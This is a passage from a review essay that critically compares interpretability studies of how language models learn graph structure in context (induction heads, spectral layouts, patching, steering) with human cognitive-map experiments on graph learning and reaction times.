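These results don't rule out that the model uses the layout, because its induction heads might rely on it. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) describes a precedent in a different task, where a model classifies an image after seeing a few labelled examples. Most of its induction heads appear just after the layer where a low-dimensional geometry has formed. Erasing this geometry reduced the share of induction heads with an accuracy above 80% from 23.29% to 1.37%. The heads need some measure of similarity to match images of the same class, because those images differ. They have less need of one in a graph walk, where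 the same words recur exactly.

Removing the previous-token heads doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either. These heads write the tags that induction heads use, and they also mix each word with its neighbours, which can produce the grid. Removing them should therefore damage both the predictions and the layout, even if the layout plays no part in prediction. The missing tags could also explain why accuracy levels off, since any remaining induction heads have nothing to match.

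In the conference abstract, Arditi claims that induction circuits can "fully" explain the performance, but the ablations don't show this. Spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.20 on a grid walk, so the remaining 0.40 is still well above chance. It may come from weaker induction heads outside the top 32, or from something else. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic sequences after removing all the induction heads it had identified. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance.

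### Erasing the grid's directions

Ransome tried to remove the layout without removing any attention heads. He found three directions that captured 93.3% of the variation across the planes from his ten runs with a fixed arrangement of words. He then erased those directions from the model's vectors in ten prompts of 1,500 words each. The probability of a valid neighbour fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. When he erased three random directions instead, it was 89.7%.

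This is evidence that the directions containing the grid matter for prediction, although it comes from an informal post that tested only one arrangement of words. The random control is also weak, because three random directions out of 4,096 hold less than 0.1% of the variation on average. In Arditi's neighbour-mixing model, the first two components alone hold 37% of the variation between words. Erasing that much makes the words harder to tell apart, which could impair a copying circuit that has to match a particular word.

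The six-node ring shows how this could damage a circuit that only copies. Give each word a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so that its similarity (inner product) is 1 with itself and 0 with every other word. Then erase the two directions that contain the circle:

| Compared with | Similarity before | Similarity after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same word | 1 | 0.67 |
| A neighbour | 0 | −0.17 |
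| A word two steps away | 0 | 0.17 |
| The opposite word | 0 | 0.33 |

The gap in similarity between the correct word and the next-closest word shrinks from 1 to 0.33. A circuit that matched words by these similarities would sometimes recall what had followed the opposite word, even though it never used the circle as a map. The effect would be smaller on a 16-word grid, where three directions account for less of the difference between words.

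Ransome also found that removing two "copy heads" and erasing the three directions did more damage together than either did alone. Removing the top 32 copy heads left accuracy at 28%, and erasing the directions as well reduced it to 20%, which is about chance. He concludes that the layout is a significant part of how these heads help, but not all of it.

The drop from 28% to 20% may have another explanation. Ransome's accuracies for the copy heads are close to Arditi's for previous-token heads, so the two sets are probably the same heads. If so, removing 32 of them had already disrupted the grid, yet erasing the grid's usual directions still lowered accuracy. Those directions must then carry other useful information, most likely about which word is which.

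Arditi found that the grid survived the removal of the induction heads and that the previous-token heads mattered for the geometry. Ransome misdescribes this result when he writes that removing the induction heads destroyed both the performance and the geometry.

### Moving a word to another node

Erasing information can cause general damage, whereas moving a vector to a chosen position makes a specific prediction. Park and colleagues tried this in 1,000 random prompts. They took the vector for the last word and changed its first two principal components to match the average for some other word on the graph. If these components determine the model's position on the graph, it should now predict neighbours of that other word. The table gives the share of tests in which its top prediction was one of them:

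| Graph | No change | Random vector | Two components | Three components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Grid | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The components clearly influence the predictions, and not only by disrupting them. Park and colleagues call their method rudimentary and claim only that the components have some causal role.

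However, a position on the graph also identifies a word, because no two words share a node. Moving "apple" to the position of "milk" makes its vector more like the vector for "milk", and a copying circuit would then predict what had followed "milk". Changing a third component raised the success rate from 0.57 to 0.68, even though two coordinates are enough to specify a position on a flat grid. Copying would explain this gain, because each additional component makes the vector more like that of the target word, whether or not the component belongs to the map. A map that uses more than two smooth patterns could also explain it, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

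### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers the graph's structure, based partly on how quickly it learns. They varied the shares of grid and ring text in their mixed prompts and fitted curves to the model's accuracy. The model learned the ring faster than the grid, and it learned the grid more slowly as the share of ring text increased. They interpret this as a bias against complex graphs, since the grid's 24 links take 96 bits to list and the ring's 16 take 64. They expected no such bias if the model were only copying.

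But a model that predicts by copying from earlier in the prompt would not treat the ring and the grid alike. A random walk on the ring returns to the same word after two steps half of the time, compared with a third of the time on the grid, so a walk on the ring contains more recent examples to copy. More ring text would also slow such a model's learning of the grid, because the prompt would contain fewer grid examples if the graphs use different words, and each word's ring successors would compete with its grid successors if they share words.

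The geometric argument also has problems. The normalized energy rose slightly as the ring became visible, although a better fit should have lowered it. The separate planes for the grid and the ring don't rule out local copying, because neighbour mixing could also produce them, though perhaps less cleanly.

To test for causes, Kowalyshyn and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. They paired a 1,400-word grid walk with a ring walk that ended on the same word. During the ring run, they replaced the vector for the last word with the one from the grid run, at a single layer. They then compared the logits of the word's grid neighbours with those of its ring neighbours. In the second column, 0 means that the model still behaved as it did after the ring walk, and 1 means that it behaved as it did after the grid walk:

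| Patched after layer | Shift toward the grid | Score for grid links absent from the ring walk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.81 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

The high values in late layers are expected, because layer 30 is the second-to-last and its vector already contains most of the model's prediction. Patching after the last layer would give exactly 1 however the model had computed its prediction, because it would transfer the prediction itself.

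The last column was supposed to address copying, but it doesn't rule it out. Kowalyshyn and colleagues call these links "held-out" and emphasise that patching favours them even though they never appeared in the ring prompt. But the patched vector came from the grid run, where the walk had crossed each link dozens of times. The model could have copied the neighbours during that run, and patching could then have carried the result into the ring run. A proper test would keep the link out of both prompts.

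Steering gives more independent evidence because it doesn't transfer a vector from a matching prompt. The researchers averaged the last word's vectors separately over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts, and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding five times this vector in new ring prompts moved the model 45% of the way toward its behaviour after a grid walk. Random vectors of the same length moved it 2%, and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Subtracting the steering vector pushed the predictions the other way.

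The model therefore has a direction that separates grid prompts from ring prompts and can affect its predictions. However, adding the vector at its natural size moved the predictions only 9% of the way, and links absent from the ring prompt remained hard to influence. The direction might help determine which remembered successors get more probability, but the experiment doesn't show that it contains a map of either graph.

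### One tag, two effects

Ransome and Arditi may disagree because they treat the layout as either useful or unused. Previous-token heads write tags that guide the induction heads at individual positions. Averaged over many positions, these tags can also produce the layout. The layout would then be a by-product of tags that the copying circuit needs, and erasing the layout's directions could damage those tags as well.

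The ablations give good evidence that previous-token heads and induction heads cause much of the model's success. Interventions by Ransome and by Park and colleagues also show that the directions containing the layout affect predictions. But none of the experiments establishes that the model uses the arrangement itself, meaning which words are close to which. The simpler explanation for these walks is that the model predicts by copying and the layout is a by-product, though nobody has ruled out that it also uses the arrangement.

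Researchers could test this by erasing the smooth patterns and the jagged patterns separately, removing the same amount of variation between words each time. Either erasure would make the words harder to tell apart, but only erasing the smooth patterns would destroy the layout. If accuracy fell much further without the smooth patterns, that would be evidence that the model uses the layout.

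## Can people and models use the learned graph for a new task?

A learner can predict most steps of a walk by recalling earlier word pairs, so settling whether it uses the graph's overall shape requires a new kind of problem rather than next-word prediction. Psychologists call an internal representation of how places or things are related a "cognitive map" if it supports inferences the learner has never practised. For example, an animal with a cognitive map of a maze could plan a route it has never taken.

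Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context, and inert if it doesn't, even if a researcher can decode it. They call it flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that produced it. A model's layout of a grid could therefore help it predict the next step of the walk and still be inert when someone asks a new question about the grid.

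### Prediction after a short delay

In their first experiment, Lepori and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only when the model had to use what it had learned. In one condition, the model's reply began with the walk, and the model continued it. In the other, the user's message contained the walk and an instruction to predict the next word, so several formatting tokens separated the last word of the walk from the prediction. They used the same Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 models, grids and lines as in their tests of the layouts, with 1,000 random assignments of words to nodes. They counted any valid neighbour as correct.

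The models reliably named a neighbour when they continued the walk directly, but struggled after the instruction. The layouts were about equally good in both conditions, and slightly better with the instruction, so worse layouts don't explain the difference. Extending the prompts to 1,500 words or pairs didn't help.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the layouts are largely inert. But a model that only copies would have the same trouble. An induction head looks up what followed the current token, and after the instruction that token is a formatting marker, not the last word of the walk. The model must find that word before it can look up the word's successors, and this extra step can fail whether or not the layout is usable.

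The order of the layers is another obstacle. At layer 10, an attention head can read only what earlier positions contained after layer 9. If the layout becomes clear only in the late layers, later positions have few layers left in which to read it and compute with it. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the information available to earlier layers might help, but they didn't test this.

### Two steps down

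The second experiment required the model to do more than name a neighbouring word. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a spatial rule without stating it. For the rule "two steps down", each example paired a word with the word two rows below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. Because the words were arbitrary, the model could learn their positions only from the walk.

A spectral layout of the 4 × 4 grid would make this rule easy to apply, because moving two rows down always lowers the vertical position by about 1.3. A model could average this shift over the examples and add it to the new word's position.

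Lepori and colleagues tested one-step and two-step rules on every graph. On the 5 × 5 grid, they also tested a rule that moved two rows down and one column across. Most prompts contained ten examples, but those for the two-step rule on the 4 × 4 grid contained six because only eight pairs fit that rule. The four open models did poorly overall. They did best on the 4 × 4 grid, reaching about 40% with both the one-step and two-step rules.

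For the one-step rule, 40% is barely better than guessing among the words that had appeared next to the query word in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculate that such guessing would score 33.3% on the 4 × 4 grid, 31.2% on the 5 × 5 grid, and 53.3% and 52.1% on the two lines.

The two-step rule is a better test because its answers are never neighbours of the query word. Choosing a word that had appeared two positions after the query word would score only about 11% on the 4 × 4 grid. But the eight pairs use each of the 16 words exactly once, so six examples rule out 12 of them. Apart from the query word, only three words remain, and guessing at random among them would be right a third of the time. The models may not have used this shortcut, but 40% is too close to 33% to be strong evidence that they used the grid.

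To test whether the models had failed because they didn't understand the rule, the researchers gave them each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy usually rose a great deal, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid with both rules. Most of the difficulty was therefore in working out the positions from the walk or using them afterwards.

The researchers also compared the layout of the words in the walk with their layout in the examples. The normalized Dirichlet energy was higher in the examples, so the layout there reflected the grid less well. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that the models didn't carry the layout over to the new task. Neighbour mixing would also lead to this result. In a two-step example, the word before the answer is not its neighbour on the grid, so a previous-token head has no neighbour to copy. Each word also appears only once or twice in the examples,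 which makes its average vector noisier.

Accuracy remained poor even with more practice within the prompt. In one version, the researchers repeated the task three times, each with a 500-word walk on a 5 × 5 grid and three examples, before asking the test question.

Matsutani and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that worked demonstrations can lead models to use such representations. They tested this with the two-step rule on five kinds of grid. They chose two steps because copying can solve the one-step rule and the three-step rule is much harder. They also dropped any question whose answer had appeared exactly two positions before or after the query word in the walk, so a model could not copy the answer from that distance. The two studies used different models and walks of very different lengths, so the disagreement may be about the conditions under which a model uses its layout.

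### Reasoning models

The open models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Lepori and colleagues also gave the spatial rules to four commercial models that reason in writing before answering: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Each prompt contained a 1,500-word walk or 1,500 pairs of neighbours.

Many of these models did much better than the open ones on lines, at least with one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt described the grid explicitly, both Gemini models scored near 100%, so they could apply the rule itself. Telling the models the grid's size and that the examples mapped one position to another also improved their scores, but not to 100%.

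Gemini 2.5 Flash often did better with written reasoning switched off, especially when predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then has to rely on its internal vectors, which may contain a better version of the graph than its written reasoning does. Gemini 2.5 Pro requires at least 128 tokens of reasoning, and this limit often made it worse.

Lepori and colleagues published the study in July 2026, but the commercial models in it date from 2025, so its results are not evidence about the much stronger models that companies have released since.

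### Relations stated in words

Models can draw new inferences from a prompt that states the relations outright. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 families, with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, and the question was about a third that followed from them. For example, if Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter, then Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The 14 settings included family trees, comparisons of age, and biological interactions. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

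Qin and colleagues then asked how the models store what they read. A model might place each person in an internal coordinate system as it reads, so that Carol's vector already contains her position relative to Alice. Or it might store only the separate links, Alice to Beth and Beth to Carol, and combine them when it is asked the question.

To find out, they built what they call a mosaic, which combines internal vectors from two prompts:

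1. The first prompt says that Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter. This makes Carol Alice's granddaughter.
2. The second prompt says that Beth is Alice's mother and Carol is Beth's daughter. This makes Carol Alice's sister.
3. The researchers keep the first prompt's vectors for the link between Alice and Beth, but take the vectors for the rest, up to and including "Carol", from the second prompt.
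4. They ask the model how Alice and Carol are related.

If Carol's vector contained her position in the whole family, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister. If it contained only her link to Beth, the model should combine that link with the one from the first prompt and treat her as Alice's granddaughter. The answers generally fit the second case. The exceptions were mostly in the family trees, where some answers shifted toward the second prompt and a few nearly matched it. So the models mainly store pairwise links and combine them when answering the question, but some information about the whole chain is also present.

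Another of their experiments separated people's names from their roles. The researchers recorded the vectors for one name in two different roles and subtracted one from the other. They then added the difference to one person's vector in a new prompt and subtracted it from another's. In most settings, the model answered as if these two people had exchanged roles. It evidently represents the structure partly independently of the names, which lets it handle names it has never seen.

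These prompts are statements in ordinary language, not walks. The relations have names, and the models learned in training that a daughter's daughter is a granddaughter. The links in a walk have no names, so the model has to work out which of them run down and which run across. It can use pairwise links to tell straight lines from diagonals, because on a square grid two words that are two steps apart in a straight line share one neighbour, while two words on a diagonal share two. But these counts don't distinguish down from across, so the model has to combine the links with the examples.

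On a chain of three people, a coordinate system also has little advantage over a list of links, since any answer requires at most two links. The advantage should be greater on a grid of 25 words, where a long route would require combining many links before the model answers. Qin and colleagues didn't test graphs of that size, so their result may not hold for the layouts that models form during long walks.

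### What people carry over from one graph to the next

A cognitive map of one graph can also help with a new graph that has the same kind of structure. *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* (Mark, Moran and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two experiments with 100 students over two days. In some of the graphs, called "hexagonal", 36 pictures lay on a sheet that wrapped around at its edges, and each picture had six neighbours. (A node in the honeycomb lattice that Park and colleagues used has at most three.) The other graphs had five communities arranged in a ring, with seven pictures in each community, and every picture again had six neighbours.

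The first experiment had 60 participants. On the first day, half learned two hexagonal graphs and the other half learned two community graphs. On the second day, everyone learned a new hexagonal graph with new pictures. They saw it only as separate pairs of neighbours, 150 in each of seven blocks, and never saw some of the links.

In the test, participants chose which of two pictures was closer to a target. Suppose A, B, C and D are the corners of a square, and a participant has seen the links A–B, B–C and C–D but never D–A. D then appears to be three links from A. If the target is A and the choice is between D and a picture E that really is three links away, the observed links give no reason to prefer either. A participant who expects the square to close will choose D.

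Participants received no feedback on these questions. Those who had learned hexagonal graphs the day before answered 54% correctly, compared with 50% for those who had learned community graphs (p = 0.016). A subset of participants produced the effect. For each of them, the probability of doing so well by chance was below 1 in 100,000, which requires a score of about 65% on a little over 200 questions.

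Mark and colleagues compared the participants with several computer models. A plain successor representation did worse than chance on the missing links. It did better than chance once the researchers rebuilt it from its seven most informative eigenvectors. Discarding the finer patterns smooths over the gap, since the two ends of a missing link inside a dense sheet have similar values in the smooth patterns. (This wouldn't work for a ring with one link missing, because the smoothest pattern makes the two ends as different as possible.)

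A low-frequency code can therefore infer missing links without information from any earlier graph. But such a code is computed anew for each graph, and the participants' success depended on what they had learned the day before. Mark and colleagues conclude that people transfer knowledge of the structure itself. Their model stores a set of smooth eigenvectors for hexagonal graphs, stretches them to fit the size of the new graph, and then infers which picture belongs at which node. They say further experiments are needed to test whether people do this.

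The groups may also have differed because the first day taught people how to study, as well as what structure to expect. If participants who had learned community graphs studied the new pairs less carefully, they would have had a poorer map of the new graph, and smoothing would have helped them less. On all the distance questions together, the scores were 56% and 52%, so the gap was no larger on the missing links than overall. The first experiment doesn't clearly separate this explanation from transfer of the hexagonal structure.

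The second experiment provides some evidence that habits of study do change. All 40 participants learned a community graph on the second day and had to navigate from one picture to another. At each step, they chose one of two neighbouring pictures or asked for two new ones. The half who had learned community graphs on the first day spent less time on each pair (p = 0.003) and reached their targets in fewer steps. They also chose connecting pictures, which link one community to the next, more often than the other group. They did so even when this took them further from the target (p = 0.006).

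Better knowledge of the distances would have made this last mistake less common, so the participants seem to have carried over a rule of thumb, "head for the exits", which usually helps in a graph with communities. Mark and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have transferred only a strategy, not the underlying structure.

### A shared pattern in the entorhinal cortex

The team later looked for transferable structure in the brain. In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex* (Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2026), 28 volunteers learned four graphs over four days. Two were hexagonal, with 36 and 42 pictures, and two had communities, with 35 and 42. On the fifth day, the volunteers saw sequences of three pictures from each graph while in an fMRI scanner.

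During training, participants judged which of two pictures was closer to a third, again without feedback. On average, they did well above chance on both kinds of graph, though some were almost perfect and others close to guessing. The sample was also favourable, because the researchers had trained two people for each place in the scanner and chosen the better performer.

Baram and colleagues could match each position in one graph with a counterpart in the other. Graphs of 36 and 42 nodes can't be matched this way, so Mark and colleagues compared groups of voxels instead of pairs of pictures. They measured which voxels became more and less active together while a person saw one graph, used PCA to find the main patterns, and calculated how much of the activity during another graph these patterns explained.

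In the right entorhinal cortex, patterns from the hexagonal graphs explained activity during hexagonal graphs better than patterns from the community graphs (peak t = 4.2, corrected p < 0.01). The effect also appeared in a region the researchers had chosen from an earlier study (p < 0.001). They infer that the entorhinal cortex represents hexagonal graphs of different sizes with the same groups of cells, much as it uses the same groups of grid cells in different rooms.

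Some of the effect could come from the pictures rather than from shared structure. Half of the hexagonal comparisons matched a graph with itself in another scanning run, so the same three-picture sequences recurred. The volunteers also learned both hexagonal graphs on the first two days and both community graphs on the next two, so the shared pattern might partly reflect when they learned them. The evidence for shared structure would be stronger if the analysis compared only graphs of different sizes and the training order varied between people.

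The researchers found no such effect for the community graphs in the entorhinal cortex, mainly because the patterns for a community graph barely matched those for the same graph in another run. Yet 26 of the 28 volunteers noticed that the pictures formed groups, and when navigating, they preferred the pictures that connected groups. Mark and colleagues suggest that nearly every three-picture sequence contained at least two pictures that did not connect groups, which would leave little variation for the method to detect.

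### How far the results can be compared

The scores look comparable only until one considers what guessing would achieve:

| Learner and task | Guessing | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open models: name the word two steps down after a walk on a 4 × 4 grid | 7% to 33%, depending on the shortcut | About 40% |
| Open models: the same task with the grid described | 7% to 33% | Over 75% for some models |
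| People: choose the closer picture across a missing link, after learning similar graphs | 50% | 54% |
| People: the same task after learning different graphs | 50% | 50% |

The human task also needs less precise knowledge. A person can choose the closer of two pictures using a blurred map that makes nearby pictures similar, but a model must get both the direction and the word right to name the word two steps down. A model could therefore fail even with a map as good as a person's, and a person who does well on distance questions might be unable to apply a spatial rule. Giving models two-choice distance questions about missing links would make the comparison much fairer.

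The closest counterpart to Mark and colleagues' task is the hidden grid in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, where a model predicted word pairs it had never seen together. However, the model had seen other word pairs that linked the same two hidden nodes, whereas Mark and colleagues' participants had to infer a link without seeing any example of it.

Transfer between graphs is also hard to compare between people and models. Lepori and colleagues repeated their task within a prompt but kept every word at the same node, which tests whether repetition helps. Mark and colleagues changed all the pictures and kept the structure. A comparable experiment would give a model walks on several grids, each with different words, and check whether it learned the last grid from fewer steps. The models in Qin and colleagues' study do apply familiar structures to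 new names, but they learned those structures in training, and the relations are named in the prompt.

The behavioural evidence for flexible use is better for people than for models, at least for some people, but it doesn't show that they use the graph-like signals in their brains. Garvert and colleagues found such a signal in volunteers who didn't need the graph, while the later scanner study found that people knew the communities well but did not find a matching entorhinal signal. None of these scanning studies changed the signal to see whether people's answers changed with it, so they can't show whether people can use it.

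## Do people and models face the same task and make the same errors?

Park and colleagues claim that people show similar results on a picture version of the task, and they cite five papers: Garvert et al. (2017), Whittington et al. (2020), Mark et al. (2020), Mark et al. (2024), and Brady, Konkle and Alvarez (2009). Only three of the five are studies of people learning a graph.

Garvert and colleagues ran the experiment most like the language-model task, and their map of the entorhinal signal is the human result most like a model's layout. In 2020 Mark and colleagues tested whether people carry knowledge from one graph to the next. They recorded only behaviour, although Park and colleagues list the study as fMRI evidence in their discussion. The 2024 paper, presumably an earlier version of the entorhinal study that Mark and colleagues published in 2026, did use fMRI, but it compared groups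 of voxels across graphs instead of mapping one graph.

The other two papers don't support the claim. Whittington and colleagues present a computational model of the hippocampal system, not an experiment on people. *Compression in visual working memory*, by Brady and colleagues, is about how people use statistical regularities to remember more of what they have just seen. It is somewhat relevant to the idea that structure makes things easier to remember, but not to walks through a graph.

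The claim depends mostly on one experiment with 23 people, which covers only part of what Park and colleagues found. Their main result is that representations reorganize suddenly as the prompt grows. Garvert and colleagues scanned their volunteers only after training, so they can't tell us whether the map formed suddenly or gradually. Without an earlier scan, they also can't rule out that the map was there from the start, although this is unlikely because they assigned pictures to nodes at random.

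### How similar are the conditions?

The table compares the three human graph-learning studies with the grid experiment. For the 2020 study, it describes the second day of that study's first experiment.

| Study | Items | Exposure | Task | Measurement and averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garvert and colleagues | 12 pictures | About 1,600 steps in an hour, with a scan the next day | Judge each picture's orientation | Brain response to each ordered pair, averaged over 23 people for the map |
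| Mark and colleagues, 2020 | 36 pictures | 1,050 separate pairs, after two other graphs the day before | Learn the links, then answer questions | Correct answers, averaged over 30 people in each group |
| Mark and colleagues, 2026 | 35 to 42 pictures in each graph | Four graphs in four days, with a scan on the fifth | Learn the links, then answer questions | Shared voxel patterns, averaged over 28 people |
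| Park and colleagues | 16 words | One prompt, of about 1,400 words in Arditi's replication | Predict the next word | One vector per word, averaged over the last 50 words of 16 prompts |

The amount of evidence is similar in the first and last rows. Garvert and colleagues showed each picture about 133 times, and a walk of 1,400 words on a 4 × 4 grid visits each word about 88 times, so a shortage of examples on one side is unlikely to explain any difference between the two results.

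The tests differ more, because people in the scanner saw the pictures in random order, so the picture before "apple" was usually not its neighbour on the graph. Park and colleagues took their vectors from the walk itself, so copying from the preceding position can help produce a model's layout, but it can't produce the entorhinal result in the same way. To match the human test, an experimenter could follow the walk with the same words in random order and look for the grid in the vectors from that second part. If the grid were still present, simple copying from the preceding word could not have created it there.

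The averages also differ in how much of the items' ordinary meaning they remove. Garvert and colleagues made a new assignment of pictures to nodes for each person, then averaged the responses by node. Any similarity between two pictures, such as two tools or two animals, tends to cancel out because those pictures sit at different nodes for different people. Park and colleagues average over prompts that share one assignment, so the words' ordinary meanings stay in the result, which is how the calendar circle could remain the largest pattern when they used the days of the week. An average of human brain signals might therefore look more purely graph-like than a model's layout just because the averaging removes the meanings. For a fair comparison, one could compute a table of distances between nodes for each of many word assignments and average the tables.

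### Slower at the border

Studies of errors and reaction times allow a more direct comparison of people and models than maps do. The most useful ones are based on Schapiro and colleagues' 15-node community graph, where every permitted step has a probability of 0.25.

*Network constraints on learnability of probabilistic motor sequences* (Kahn, Karuza and colleagues, 2017) turned walks on this graph into a typing task. People saw a row of five squares and pressed the keys that matched the one or two squares outlined in red. Five single keys and ten pairs make 15 combinations, one for each node. The researchers randomized each person's starting position and direction of travel, and corrected for some combinations being harder to press than others.

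Over 1,500 trials, the 30 people who began with this graph were 63.6 ms slower when the sequence crossed into another community than when it stayed inside one (95% confidence interval 29 to 98 ms). Lynn and colleagues used the same task with a larger sample and found a difference of 35 ms (p < 0.001). People also made more mistakes at the crossings. The studies share two authors and a method, so they aren't fully independent, but Lynn and Bassett's review cites similar results from other experiments.

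Lynn and colleagues also compared the community graph with a lattice, a 3 × 5 grid that wraps around at its edges. Both graphs have 15 nodes with four neighbours each. People were 23 ms faster on the community graph, even though every step on both graphs is equally likely.

A slow key press can reflect more than surprise. Kahn and colleagues point out that the slowing resembles the delay when people switch tasks or begin a new chunk of a practised sequence. On these accounts, people have learned the communities, but the delay comes from preparing a new set of responses. A language model's next-word probabilities don't have this ambiguity, because researchers can read them directly.

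### What a perfect counter would expect

After a long walk, someone who counts perfectly how often each step has occurred will expect each of the four neighbours with a probability of 0.25. Surprise, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of an event's probability, so every permitted step carries 2 bits of surprise, and this person has no reason to slow down at a border.

Now suppose the learner also counts two-step paths, at half the weight. Its table of expectations is

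(P + 0.5P²)/1.5,

where dividing by 1.5 makes each row add up to 1. The result depends on how many neighbours two linked nodes have in common:

- A gateway and its partner in the next community have none. The expectation is 0.25/1.5 = 0.167.
- A gateway and an interior node of the same community have two. Two of the 16 two-step paths from one lead to the other, so the expectation is (0.25 + 0.5 × 2/16)/1.5 = 0.208.
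- Two interior nodes of the same community have three, which gives (0.25 + 0.5 × 3/16)/1.5 = 0.229.

The memory-error model of Lynn and colleagues extends this to paths of every length. They fitted its precision, β, to 358 sequences of reaction times. Perfect counting best described 40 of the sequences, and 73 showed no sign of the graph. The remaining 245 had an average β of 0.30, which corresponds to a factor h of 0.74 for each further step back in memory.

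The table gives the expected probability of each kind of step, with the surprise in brackets. The last two rows give the total expected probability for all four valid neighbours.

| Step | Perfect counter | Two-step smoothing | Memory-error model, β = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across a border | 0.25 (2 bits) | 0.167 (2.58 bits) | 0.106 (3.23 bits) |
| Between a gateway and an interior node | 0.25 (2 bits) | 0.208 (2.26 bits) | 0.163 (2.61 bits) |
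| Between two interior nodes | 0.25 (2 bits) | 0.229 (2.13 bits) | 0.183 (2.45 bits) |
| Total from a gateway | 1 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Total from an interior node | 1 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

In the fits, raising the expected probability by 0.01 made people about 7 ms faster on average. At β = 0.30, the average expected probability is 0.064 higher for steps within a community than for crossings, so the model predicts a delay of about 47 ms at crossings. The observed average delay was 35 ms, but that includes people whose reaction times showed no blurring. The agreement is reasonable for a calculation that multiplies two averages.

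A separate memory test provides some independent evidence for the memory errors. Lynn and colleagues asked people whether a letter matched the one shown one, two or three steps earlier. False matches declined exponentially with distance from the correct position, with a β of 0.32. But across individuals, the β estimated from this test correlated at only 0.28 with the β estimated from reaction times (p = 0.047). The test therefore supports the general form of the memory errors more strongly than their use in explaining any one person's reaction times.

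### Learning or just recency?

People respond faster to something they have seen recently. After several steps inside a community, they have seen its members more recently than those of the next community, so they could slow down at the border without having learned anything about the graph.

On these graphs, the two explanations are mathematically hard to separate. A random walk on a graph with equal degrees has the same statistics forwards and backwards. The probability that it was at node j exactly n steps before it reached node i is therefore the entry for i and j in Pⁿ, the same as the probability that it will be there n steps later. Imagine someone who has learned nothing and expects recent items to return, with an expectation that shrinks by a factor h for each step back. Averaged over a long walk, this person's expectations are

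(1 − h)(P + hP² + h²P³ + …) = (1 − h)P(I − hP)⁻¹,

which is exactly the formula of the memory-error model.

The average delay on a random walk could reflect either learning or recency. Lynn and colleagues removed the effect of recency statistically, and also compared stimuli that had last appeared the same number of trials earlier. The delay remained under both controls.

They then used Hamiltonian walks, which visit every node once before returning to any. The delay remained (p = 0.010). This is a strict test because the crossings in such a walk are usually forced. A walk that enters a community through one gateway has to visit the three interior nodes and leave through the other gateway, where crossing is the only move left. Someone who kept track of which items had appeared would find the crossing the easiest step to predict.

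Kahn and colleagues had a less clear result. They gave 59 people 1,500 steps of a random walk followed by 500 steps of Hamiltonian walks, and the delay in the second part was only 7 ms (95% confidence interval −13 to 27 ms). The true delay could be zero or nearly as large as the one Lynn and colleagues found on random walks. But people with a larger delay in the first part tended to have a larger one in the second (r = 0.8), which suggests that something carried over. People probably do learn about the communities, but recency may account for a good part of the delay on random walks. Lynn and colleagues leave the role of recency to future work.

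### Some impossible steps are worse than others

A learner that counted transitions perfectly would respond in the same way to every transition it had never seen. Lynn and colleagues tested this on a ring of 15 nodes, each linked to its nearest and next-nearest neighbours. They inserted 50 jumps between unlinked nodes into a walk of 1,500 steps. People slowed down for all of these jumps, but they were 28 ms slower when the jump spanned three or four links than when it spanned two (p = 0.011).

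The researchers conclude that people learn the distances between all the nodes in the graph. This conclusion is stronger than the data require, because memory slips alone would produce the same gradient. Such slips connect nodes two links apart more often than nodes four links apart, even if the person keeps no separate record of distance.

On the community graph, two-step smoothing makes a more specific prediction about wrong answers. From a gateway, it assigns a probability of 0.063 to the other gateway of the same community and 0.021 to each interior node of the neighboring community, although all of these nodes are two links away. A learner that relied on link distance would choose each of them equally often, but a smoothing learner would choose the other gateway three times as often as any one of the interior nodes.

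### What the usual score misses

Kapl and colleagues and Kowalyshyn and colleagues score their models essentially as Park and colleagues do, by rule-following accuracy. Two-step smoothing lowers this score to an average of 0.84 on the community graph. But a copier that never smooths would also score 0.84 if it put 16% of its probability on irrelevant words and split the rest equally among the four neighbours.

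The score can't distinguish two-step smoothing from copying because it sums the neighbours' probabilities. To tell them apart, we can compare the probabilities of a single gateway's neighbours. Under two-step smoothing, the neighbour across the border gets 0.8 times as much probability as each interior neighbour, while a copier gives them all equal probability. Overall accuracy doesn't affect this ratio, so the same test can be used on mediocre and excellent models.

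The standard score is more useful if researchers compare two graphs, as Lynn and colleagues did. Two-step smoothing leaves a probability of 0.71 for the valid neighbours on the 3 × 5 lattice, compared with 0.84 on the community graph. A copier would score the same on both graphs, because they have the same number of nodes and degree. An experimenter could run this test with existing code by changing only the list of links.

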